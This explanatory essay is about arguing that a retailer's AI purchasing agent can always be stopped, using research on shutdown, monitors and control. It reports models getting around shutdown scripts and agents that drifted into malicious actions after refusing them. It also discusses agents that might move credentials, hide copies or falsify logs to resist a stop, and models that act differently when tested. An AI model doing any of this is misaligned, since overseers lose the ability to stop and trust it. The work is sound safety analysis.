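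Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The machinery caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. About 12 people walked past before someone called the emergency services roughly 18 minutes later, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. A transit employee stopped the escalator after more than 20 minutes, and the man died ten days later. Each end of the escalator had a red button marked "STOP". The transit authority said in a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident* that anyone can press it in an emergency.

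Shutdown control was about as direct here as it can be, because the danger was visible, the button was close by and nobody needed permission to press it. Perez reports that the transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. According to WHDH (2026), a Boston television station, the rider just ahead pressed it, and the victim escaped with a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, but two accidents are too few to tell, and the second victim had somebody right beside them.

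Trained professionals also fail to use stops that are available to them. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing, climb away and try again (a go-around) if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that only around 3% of those lead to a go-around. In 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and about 12 of those would lead to a go-around.

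Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, surveyed pilots and their managers to find the reasons. Pilots thought the criteria for a go-around were unrealistic. Managers were mostly disengaged from the problem, and the industry had come to accept non-compliance as normal. Pilots also had some reason to hesitate, because crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. So the 3% figure does not mean pilots were wrong the other 97% of the time. Blajev and Curtis wanted to revise the criteria, partly because the existing guidance might encourage go-arounds when the risk was very low.

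The retailer could easily create the same problem. If its rules require a stop after every odd order, staff will learn to ignore them, and if each stop leaves orders half-finished, staff will put off stopping. Blajev and Curtis thought automated alerts could be the most effective improvement for aviation. They also wanted airlines to set targets for compliance and to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew.

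Repetition also wears down people's attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before each action, and refusing stops that action. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

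The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic check. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain except as habit or fatigue. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. People may judge better when they make fewer, larger decisions.

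Vermeer told Hall that companies also have incentives not to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because shutting down a system disrupts operations and puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. At the retailer, if a buyer halts ordering on a busy afternoon, people can see the loss this causes but not the loss she may have prevented. A safety case that relies on her to halt ordering therefore needs evidence that staff do so in practice, such as records of unannounced drills.

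### Gradual drift

All of this assumes that the agent will at some point do something noticeable. Suppose the purchasing agent raises its weekly order for printer paper by 8% each week because the previous week's supply ran out. No single increase would worry a buyer, but after nine weeks the order has doubled. An agent that drifts like this can cause harm even though no single step would justify shutting it down.

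In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to predict when an agent's small steps will add up to a violation. In one example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leak data. They ran an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model 357 times on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. After every step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful kind of tool it had used and whether anyone could undo its actions. They used these records to assign one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

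They then treated each run as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each level next depends only on the current level. Once a run reaches "violated" it stays there, since nobody can unsend an email. Across all tasks, an agent at the mild level had a 13% chance of going straight to a violation on its next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, where the chance of a violation on each step was 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore:

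0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

Extending the calculation to five steps gives an average of about 46%, but the figure varies widely by kind of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level.

Dhodapkar and Pishori used these probabilities to build a monitor that raises an alarm when the risk of a violation gets too high. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step on its own caught only 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%.

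The comparison supports the idea that judging steps one at a time misses drift, but the monitor is less impressive than it looks because it has access to the task type, which nearly determines the outcome in these data. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. Simply flagging every communication and data-handling task would have performed about as well as the monitor, catching 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagging 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The labels may also be too harsh. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that they recorded which tools the agent used but not what it wrote, so an email could count as a leak even if the agent had removed the confidential parts.

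The length of the warning also matters. If each of the purchasing agent's orders were one step, a warning of 3.7 steps would last about seven seconds at peak. No clerk or buyer could respond in that time, so the monitor would have to trigger the stop itself.

An agent's own objections are not a reliable warning either. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that explicitly refused a malicious request and later began carrying it out, often starting with a mild step such as inspecting files. The agent program did not treat the refusal as final, so it kept running the model, which proposed new actions. Ending the task at the first refusal would prevent this kind of drift.

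It would not help with the printer paper, which the agent never had any reason to refuse. A cap on each week's order might not help for months. A cap on how much the order can grow over a quarter would catch the problem sooner, but it would also block the agent when the retailer really needed twice as much paper.

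## The argument that an agent will remain interruptible, premise by premise

A cap on orders addresses only one kind of problem. To argue that its staff can always stop the purchasing agent, the retailer needs a claim about the whole system, supported by smaller claims that together imply it.

### The top claim

The retailer might put its name to this:

> Whenever the purchasing agent begins to place orders or make payments it should not, the agent and everything it has started will reach the safe state within five minutes of that point and within two minutes of the call to stop. They will stay there until a duty buyer or the finance manager restarts them. This will fail on at most one occasion in 100. The claim covers the next three months and the model version, tools and suppliers listed in the appendix.

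Three of the five minutes are for noticing the fault and calling for a stop, and two are for the stop itself. At peak, the agent places 60,000 euros of orders in five minutes, or more if the fault makes the orders larger, so the retailer has to be able to bear that loss.

The claim rests on seven premises:

1. Coverage: the available stops reach every running part of the agent.
2. Noticing: somebody or something notices the need to stop in time.
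3. Authority: someone entitled to stop the agent can give the order, and the systems that receive it can tell that it is genuine.
4. Effect: the order takes effect wherever staff send it.
5. Non-interference: no agent prevents the stop or falsifies the evidence that staff rely on.
6. Safe state: the halted agent, and the work it leaves behind, cause no further unacceptable harm.
7. Persistence: all of this stays true for three months, while the model, the tools and the way people use them change.

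An example shows why the premises are enough. Suppose the agent starts ordering goods twice. Someone notices, someone entitled to stop the agent gives a genuine order, and the order takes effect at every stop site. Everything halts because those sites cover every running part and no agent interferes. The halted state is safe, and because the premises persist, this works in the third month as well as the first. If one premise is false, the retailer may still stop the agent safely by luck, but its safety case no longer supports the claim that the agent will remain interruptible.

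Effect and non-interference need different evidence. Effect concerns whether the shutdown machinery works when nothing opposes it, which engineers can test by repetition. Repetition is less useful for testing non-interference, because a thousand successful stops of a cooperative agent are weak evidence about an agent that tries to keep running.

The claim allows one failure in 100 occasions. Each of the first six premises can fail on a particular occasion, and they share that allowance. An equal split allows each premise one failure in 600 occasions.

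Safety engineers would object to starting from the wording of a claim. Feakins and colleagues explain that people in the field first identify the hazards and work out how to control them, and the safety case reflects that work. This matters here because the stop controls some hazards but not others. Double orders build up over minutes, so a five-minute stop limits the damage. If the agent emails the retailer's confidential prices to a competitor, the harm is complete in a second. The retailer needs some other protection against that, and should not suggest in its safety case that the stop provides it.

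### Coverage and the problem of the complete list

Suppose that in March one of the helper agents opened an account with an office-supplies marketplace, saved the company card there and set up a monthly repeat order. In June the agent goes wrong. A buyer notices at once and gives a genuine shutdown order. The credentials are revoked and the servers shut down within a minute, nothing resists, and staff have a list of every payment under way. On 1 July the marketplace charges the card again. Only the coverage premise failed, because nobody knew about the account.

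The natural evidence for coverage is an inventory. The practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a company must begin with a register of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. One of them warned that companies are creating thousands of agents without clear accountability. For the purpose of stopping an agent, the retailer needs four lists:

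| What to list | Where to look | What the search can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Helper agents | The agent program's launch records, and the programs running on its servers | Helpers that the agent started on another machine |
| Credentials | The retailer's password store, and each service's list of active keys | Accounts that the agent opened itself |
| Copies | Cloud provider C's list of servers, and developer A's records of who is calling the model | A copy that runs on another cloud and calls another developer's model |
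| Scheduled jobs | The servers' own schedulers | Repeat orders and delayed emails that outside services hold |

A company can usually keep a list of its staff because everyone joins through the personnel department, but agents have no equivalent. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that anyone who can call a model over the internet can create an agent, so a company has to measure how many it has. They add that other safeguards cannot make up for an agent missing from the list. An identity check works only on an agent that presents itself, a permission check only on one that asks, and a log only on one that acts through the logged channel, so an agent that does none of these escapes all three.

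Credentials are often managed no better. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an analysis in which software accounts outnumbered human accounts by 144 to 1. It also reports that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identity, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If the retailer's 20 helpers share a key, the credential list has one entry for all of them, and that entry looks the same if a twenty-first program uses the key. Even a full list of issued keys may be insufficient. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), revoking an agent's current credentials is not enough when a company retires the agent or suspects that someone has compromised its identity. For example, the retailer cannot revoke the marketplace login because it never issued it.

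Commercial tools help with part of the search. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, describes software inventories that refresh every few hours. These list installed products, but they miss agents that need no installer and don't show whether anyone uses an installed tool. Microsoft's Defender instead looks for running agent processes. It counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so 20 helpers of one type under one account on one server count as a single agent. Defender would also miss the 2 a.m. job until it started.

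A better method is to compare lists from different sources. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend checking for disagreements between the code that creates agents, the record of what is deployed, and the record of which credentials exist. An agent that appears in the code but never runs is harmless, but a running program that holds a credential and doesn't appear in the code needs an explanation. They have written separate software for this search but have not yet added it to their working system, so they have no figures on how much it finds.

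Comparing two lists can also show roughly how many credentials are missing from both. Suppose one team searches the password store and the services' settings and finds 40 credentials. A second team works only from network logs and finds 30, of which 24 are on the first team's list. The first team therefore found 80% of the second team's credentials. If it found the same share of all credentials, the total is about 40 / 0.8 = 50. Together the teams found 46, so about four are missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low when some credentials are hard for both teams to find, which may be true of those for an account that an agent opened with an outside company.

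Records of the agent's actions have a similar weakness. Oswal and Cadeddu's system signs each record so that a customer can check it independently, but a set of genuine records may still have gaps. The system's exports therefore state whether the set is complete, and the answer has to default to "no" when the software cannot determine this. Oswal and Cadeddu admit they got this wrong at first.

The retailer can avoid some of the searching by changing the system. It could set the ordering service to reject any request without a current credential, and tell its suppliers to accept only orders that carry a number from that service. An unknown helper might keep running, but it could not commit the retailer to a purchase. The retailer would need a complete list of the ways to spend its money, which is much shorter than a list of every program, and staff could test the arrangement by trying to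 order without a number. Recording refused attempts would also help staff see what their agents are trying to do. Oswal and Cadeddu's system, for example, blocks every action that no rule permits and records what kind of action it was.

The saved card is the strongest defeater for this design, because a marketplace that already holds a card has no reason to ask for an order number. Letting only the payment service handle the card number, and never the agent program, would remove most of the risk. The retailer would have to set this up before the agent first runs, because no later inventory could show for certain that the agent had never given the number to anyone.

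### The other six premises

The premise that problems will be noticed can fail even when the stop itself works. For example, a dishonest supplier might invoice the agent for goods that never arrive. If each invoice is for about 400 euros, like an average order, it triggers no limit, and nobody uses the stop until the annual stocktake reveals the missing goods. To support the premise, the retailer can have staff slip false invoices and duplicate orders into the agent's work without warning, and time how long it takes before someone or something calls for a stop.

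But people can only plant faults they have thought of. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The developer cannot test a model for attacks that nobody has imagined, so it promises to monitor for them after release. It must then estimate how often monitoring will miss such an attack, which it cannot do for the same reason. The retailer is better off because it can cap total spending whatever the fault is.

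Perez illustrates the authority premise with an agent that lets a connected oven overheat when the only person in the kitchen is a child who has no account. The fault is obvious and the stop would work, but nobody present can order it. At the retailer, the equivalent is a night guard who sees the alarm while the duty buyer's phone is off. Rotas, access lists and night-time drills are the evidence to collect. Perez also describes a rule California adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, which lets any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The retailer's plan goes further by letting anyone pause the agent.

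The authority premise also has to cover restarts. If an impostor can pose as the finance manager and switch the agent back on, the agent may not stay stopped. This is a more serious defeater than an absent buyer, because a longer rota can cover an absence but wouldn't keep out an impostor.

The effect premise can fail because of an ordinary design decision. To save time, a payment service might check each credential once an hour and remember the answer. If the buyer revokes the credential, payments could continue for up to 59 minutes even though everyone can see that it is revoked. Timed trials on the real system would reveal this delay. Oswal and Cadeddu avoid it by checking the state of the stop before each action. Common-cause failure is harder to rule out. If all the stops require staff to log in through one identity service, an outage there disables every stop at once.

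An agent could violate the non-interference premise even if every other premise held. It might see the first credential disappear and move the rest to another machine, or mark open orders as cancelled. The premise can be supported by experiments on whether models behave this way and by proof that the agent's permissions do not let it interfere with the stops or the logs. The most serious defeater for the experiments is that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. For the proof, the most serious defeater is that the agent may find a flaw in the permissions before the engineers do.

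The safe-state premise can fail even when every part of the agent has halted. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and has a coding agent write some of their software. RobotCorp claims that it can take the agent down, but the case lists code already in shipped products as a challenge to that claim, because this code may keep moving robot arms after the agent has stopped. For the purchasing agent, staff can gather evidence by stopping it in the middle of payments and comparing its list of unfinished business with the bank's records. The defeater to look for is work that the agent has already handed to somebody else.

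The persistence premise is that the other six stay true. All six may be true on the day the retailer signs, but if somebody connects the agent five weeks later to a new supplier's website that stores card details itself, the coverage premise is no longer true. A change log and a rule about which changes require new tests would support the persistence premise, if staff follow them. However, the retailer cannot log a change it does not know about. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that the company behind a model may update it without notice, so a customer cannot assume that the system it tested is the one it is running.

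### How doubt adds up

Suppose the retailer is 98% confident in each premise. The claim needs all seven, so its confidence in the claim is lower. If the seven doubts are independent, the confidences multiply:

0.98⁷ ≈ 0.868

If the seven premises are independent, confidence in the claim is 0.98^7, or about 87%. If the retailer doesn't know how the doubts are related, it can add them up. Each premise has a 2% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 7 × 2% = 14%, and confidence in the claim is at least 86%. If all the doubts depend on one underlying fact, such as whether an engineer recorded the system correctly, then the premises are either all true or all false, and confidence is 98%.

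When every premise has to be true, overlapping doubts therefore make it more likely that the whole argument holds. With backup stops, only one has to work, so overlapping causes of failure make the system less safe. Two stops that each fail 2% of the time will both fail 0.04% of the time if their failures are independent. If they share a single cause of failure, they may both fail 2% of the time, and the second stop then adds no protection.

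Barrett and colleagues worked through a closely related example, the claim that a company could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days. They gave its three supporting claims illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, and allowed for some doubt about the reasoning that joined them. Multiplying the confidences, including confidence in the reasoning, gave about 20% for the main claim. Adding up the doubts instead gave a lower bound of zero on that confidence. For 95% confidence in this whole fragment of a safety case, which also had seven components, each component would have needed about 99.3%. They thought this would be extremely difficult to reach, and the fragment was only a small part of a full safety case.

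These percentages measure confidence in the claim, which is itself about a probability, that the stop fails at most one time in 100. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, a listener can be 95% confident in the next one. If the retailer is 87% sure that the stop works at least 99% of the time, it can count on the stop working only about 86% of the time (0.87 × 0.99), because the safety case gives no minimum success rate if the claim is false. The retailer could be more confident in a weaker claim, such as one that allows one failure in 20.

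Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues used, concluded that reliable absolute numbers may often be unattainable, so such figures shouldn't be taken too literally. Their method also assesses an argument's logic before its probabilities. If reviewers can neither confirm nor rule out a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one. One possible saved card that nobody has investigated would leave the retailer's whole case unsupported, whatever percentages were assigned to the other premises.

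The arithmetic is more useful for deciding what to work on. Suppose the retailer is 80% confident in coverage and 99% confident in each of the other six premises. Its confidence in the claim then lies between 74% and 80%. Perfecting the other six would not raise it above 80%, whereas raising confidence in coverage to 99% would guarantee at least 93%. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much damage they would do, how likely they are to be true and how much effort it would take to settle them.

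### Four types of argument

So far the evidence has come mostly from logs, drills and permissions. Research on AI safety cases has concentrated on arguments about the AI itself. Most of it builds on four types of argument that Clymer and colleagues set out in 2024. They compare the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond.

An inability argument claims that the AI could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. Testers list the ways an AI could cause the harm and design safe stand-in tasks that require the same skills. They then train the model to do those tasks as well as it can, and show that it still fails. For the retailer, a stand-in task might be copying a credential to a new server and starting a second agent program there. Failure even after training would support non-interference, and it would also support coverage because there would be no hidden copies to find.

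Clymer and colleagues rated this kind of evidence as practical and potentially strong, but expected it to stop working as models improved. It has weakened as they predicted. In March 2024 they wrote that evaluations strongly suggested current AI systems were unable to escape to an unmonitored server, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment onto the open internet. The retailer also deliberately lets the purchasing agent start helpers and schedule jobs, so nobody can argue that it is unable to do so.

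A control argument is that restrictions around the AI would prevent the harm even if the AI tried to cause it. It can support the non-interference premise and much of the coverage and effect premises.

A trustworthiness argument claims that the AI could cause the harm but will not. It directly addresses the non-interference premise. It can also help with the noticing premise, if the agent reports its own mistakes, and with the safe-state premise, if the agent honestly reports its unfinished orders. It does not support the effect premise, because the agent's good behaviour cannot fix a broken stop mechanism.

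The hard part is showing that good behaviour will last. Clymer and colleagues list three ways it might not. A rare input could trigger bad behaviour that testers never saw, conditions in use could differ from those in the tests, or the AI could be waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. They expected that ruling out the last would take fundamental advances in research. The retailer also faces the problem that most of the evidence belongs to developer A. The RobotCorp paper found that developers of the most advanced models do not give customers a safety case for the model to build into their own. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents, 25 of which had no published results from internal safety tests.

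A deference argument relies on an AI advisor whose judgement is at least as good as a human expert's, much as the owner of the diamond might hire a security firm and take its manager's word that the diamond is safe. An advisor that could read all the retailer's code and logs might give an opinion on any of the seven premises, including whether an inventory is complete. But the retailer would first need a trustworthiness argument for the advisor. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought AI was far from credible enough for this role. Models have since become much more capable, which improves their judgement but does not prove that they are honest. If the advisor and the purchasing agent were built on the same model, one hidden fault could affect both.

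None of the four types deals with authority. Whether a buyer is on duty at night, and whether the payment service can recognise her, does not depend on what the AI can or will do. These questions fit under what Clymer and colleagues call "deployment assumptions", which a developer justifies before turning to the AI's behaviour. This approach suits a developer whose main worry is the model, but for the retailer these assumptions make up a large part of the case.

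Later authors have changed the scheme. The UK AI Security Institute's template on hacking is an inability argument, and the institute's researchers have also sketched a control case. Barrett and colleagues describe the first three types but do not mention deference. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* instead classifies arguments by their form of reasoning, as demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based or normative, and accepts that one argument may fit several categories. This classification can include arguments about authority and effect. For example, the retailer could make a comparative argument that staff can halt the agent at least as quickly as they used to halt a human buyer's orders.

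When a system's model keeps changing, the older scheme has the advantage of separating arguments that depend on what the model can do from those that depend on how it behaves. If developer A releases a more capable model, an inability argument may fail the same day. A trustworthiness argument needs new evidence, because the old tests were on a different model. A payment service that checks the credential every time will refuse the new model's payments as it did the old one's, unless the new model can get around the check.

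## Will the agent work against being stopped?

The purchasing agent can start helpers, schedule jobs and send email, and it could use any of these to get around a stop. The fifth premise of the retailer's argument, non-interference, is that no agent prevents the stop or falsifies the evidence that staff rely on. Support for this premise has to come partly from how the model behaves. Theorists have worked out when an agent has a reason to resist being stopped, and researchers have begun to measure how often real models resist.

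### Why an agent might resist

An agent can resist being switched off without having a survival instinct, because it would achieve less of nearly any goal once it was off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Zhang, Li and colleagues report in *SurvAIval* (2026) that Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that if nothing can happen after shutdown, then for most reward functions the best policy on average is to avoid shutdown.

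*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Resisting shutdown could set back that goal more than it advances the others. So an agent has a reason to resist, but its reasons not to may be stronger. A safety case should therefore list resistance as a hazard even if nobody designed the agent to resist, though we can't tell from this argument how likely it is.

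### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a human switch it off. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a large order. It puts a 60% chance on the order being worth 10 to the retailer and a 40% chance on it losing 10. Its options are worth:

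- Placing the order: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Asking a buyer who never makes mistakes: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

The agent expects to do better by asking the buyer before it places an order than by ordering without asking, because the buyer will block the order if it is bad and allow it if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human makes no mistakes, the agent never loses by waiting for the human's decision, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action would turn out well or badly.

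Real buyers make mistakes. If the buyer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the order is good or bad, asking is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4 this comes to 2, the same as placing the order without asking. If the buyer is wrong more than 40% of the time, the agent does better by not asking her. This threshold falls as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure that the order is good, it should ask only if the buyer is wrong less than 10% of the time. In this example, the agent defers only while it expects the buyer to be wrong less often than it would be itself.

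An agent that is certain about what a human wants will let the human stop it only if the human never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an agent is sometimes right to bypass the human. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions are typically unrealistic. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) identifies a problem with how developers train models. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better without letting them say that they cannot rank the two. People then choose inconsistently, so they look error-prone to a machine that learns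 from their choices. In the paper's model, a machine that ignores its own uncertainty will always evade supervision by such people.

Based on the game, the retailer can aim for an agent that treats a stop as evidence that it has misjudged the work. To rely on the theorem, the retailer would have to show that the agent pursues the retailer's interests, is unsure what they are, and trusts the staff's judgement more than its own. Nobody can establish these facts just by inspecting a language model. The agent's trust in the staff's judgement may also decline over time, because a model that gets better at purchasing than the buyers has less reason to defer to them.

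### Learning from interruptions

The Off-Switch Game is played once, but an agent that keeps learning will be stopped many times and may adapt. If buyers halt it whenever it tries a new supplier, it could learn to avoid new suppliers, or to try them at night when buyers aren't watching.

Orseau and Armstrong defined a "safely interruptible" learner, which avoids this problem. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), interruptions do not stop such a learner from eventually learning the best policy for its task. During training, it obeys interruptions with a probability that rises towards 1, so it explores enough to learn but ends up responding to them. Q-learning, a standard method, meets the definition if the learner explores enough. It estimates an action's value by assuming that the best action follows, so an interruption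 after the action does not lower the estimate.

This result is about how an agent learns, so a safety case that uses it needs evidence of where the purchasing agent learns. The model does not change between calls, but the agent program's memory does. A stored note that buyers stop large orders could lead the agent to place many small ones. Developer A may also train its next model on records of interrupted work. The retailer can inspect the memory but has to ask A about the training.

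### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems about agents' preferences that show why this is hard. In his sense, an agent prefers one thing to another if it reliably chooses the first over the second.

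The first theorem covers situations in which the agent can affect only the probability that someone presses the button. It assumes that the agent ranks outcomes consistently, regardless of which other options are available, and prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent to shifting probability between outcomes it ranks equally, thinks at least one step ahead, and does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. An agent that meets these conditions will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers it unpressed, and will try to cause it to be pressed if it prefers it pressed.

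The second theorem shows that such preferences will be common. It also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Suppose the purchasing agent prefers more filled orders to fewer, and could fill from zero to five orders either in a short day that ends in shutdown or in a longer day. There are 36 ways to pair a short day with a long one. Each short day can tie with at most one long day, because the agent never ranks two long days with different numbers of orders equally. So at most six pairs are ties, and in at least 30 pairs the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

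The third theorem concerns patience. If an agent will ever accept less now in return for more later, it will also give up something now to influence whether someone presses the button later, and more patient agents will give up more. A purchasing agent needs some patience, for example to buy stock before Christmas.

Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would like to eat something disgusting it found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running, but no longer prefer this once somebody asks it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also care about not defying them. Thornley argued in 2024 that it would be hard to train an aversion to tampering that is broad and strong enough to rely on. Thorstad answers that such training is needed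 only if the agent is already inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop.

Thorstad argues about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and he does not dispute that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. The retailer's claim could fail over a few thousand euros of unwanted stock, so his objection does little to support it. The theorems are still useful for questioning a developer. If A says that its agent will never tamper with a stop, it should be able to show which of the theorems' conditions the agent does not meet.

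### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley proposes breaking the completeness condition by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (possible histories of the agent) of the same length. Such an agent prefers five filled orders to four if both histories last a day, but it has no preference between a one-day history and a two-day history, however many orders it fills in each.

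Suppose the agent can allow a stop or spend some effort resisting it:

| | Shut down after one hour | Shut down after two hours | Expected orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the stop | 90% chance, 10 orders filled | 10% chance, 20 orders filled | 11 |
| Resist the stop | 10% chance, 9 orders filled | 90% chance, 19 orders filled | 18 |

An agent that maximises expected orders resists being stopped, because resisting gives 18 expected orders and allowing the stop gives 11. Thornley's agent only compares histories of equal length. Allowing the stop gives 10 orders instead of 9 if the agent runs for one hour, and 20 instead of 19 if it runs for two, so Thornley's agent allows the stop.

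Having no preference about being stopped keeps the agent from resisting only when resisting means giving something up, which Thornley thinks is almost always true. The agent might still block a stop by accident, for example by building something useful on top of the button. Exact copies of the agent would also lack the preference, but a helper that runs on a different model might not.

Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with agents that collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button makes the game longer. Thorstad reports that the trained agents chose almost evenly between the available game lengths and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed. He objects that this hurts performance, because the agent still picks the shorter game about half the time even when a longer one offers far more coins.

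A retailer relying on this proposal would have to show that the lack of preference carries over from the grid to a language model that handles real orders. The retailer would also need to know how much useful work it was giving up.

### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues would instead rank the stop command above everything else the agent does. Rewarding obedience is not enough. Suppose obeying a stop is worth 100 points to the agent and each order is worth one. At 30 orders a minute, the agent gains more by ignoring the stop if it expects to keep running for more than 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A larger reward only lengthens that time. An infinite reward would make the agent useless. Infinity plus five is no bigger than infinity plus one, so the agent could not tell a good order from a bad one.

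One solution is a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the stop command, and it considers the orders only if the options tie. No number of orders can outweigh obeying a stop command, but the agent can still tell good orders from bad ones.

This ranking is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. If the examples do not record whether the person had asked for a stop, the machine learns whichever choice was more common, so it always favours running or always favours shutting down. Benavoli and colleagues therefore think designers should build the priority in directly. They add that the agent's surroundings must be able to cope with a sudden stop, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot that switches off.

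The agent may still weigh the stop command against its task, even if its instructions call the command its top priority. The retailer could test for this by making the unfinished work increasingly valuable and checking whether the agent still obeys. If the agent disobeyed, that would disprove absolute priority, but passing the test would show only that it obeys at the values the retailer tried.

### An agent that seeks its own shutdown

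*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. Normally the AI cannot reach its off switch, so it does useful work as its second choice. The switch sits between an inner and an outer barrier. The outer barrier is as strong as possible, but the inner one is weak enough that any AI with worrying abilities could get through it and switch itself off. For example, the designers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down after a single visit. If the AI ever gained unrestricted access to the web, it would go there first.

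The inner barrier has to hold most of the time. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working.

Conitzer himself raises many problems with the idea. The AI might start other AIs first to make sure its shutdown succeeds. People might restart the AI behind a stronger inner barrier after each shutdown, until the valve no longer protects them. A model previously trained to complete every task might finish its work before shutting down.

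The purchasing agent already needs access to email and payments, so the valve could respond only if the agent gained more than that, such as administrative control of the servers. The safety case would have to show that every dangerous ability opens the inner barrier. That requires a complete list of dangerous abilities, which may be harder to compile than a list of credentials.

### Do clear instructions solve the problem?

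The proofs apply to agents with particular preferences, and nobody has shown that today's language models have those preferences. Experiments avoid this problem by observing what models do, but researchers disagree about what the results mean.

Thorstad reviews a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which some leading models got around a shutdown script to continue a task. Clearer instructions reduced this but did not eliminate it in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were still not clear enough. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models once they were told how to let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when they were told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a model trying to preserve itself.

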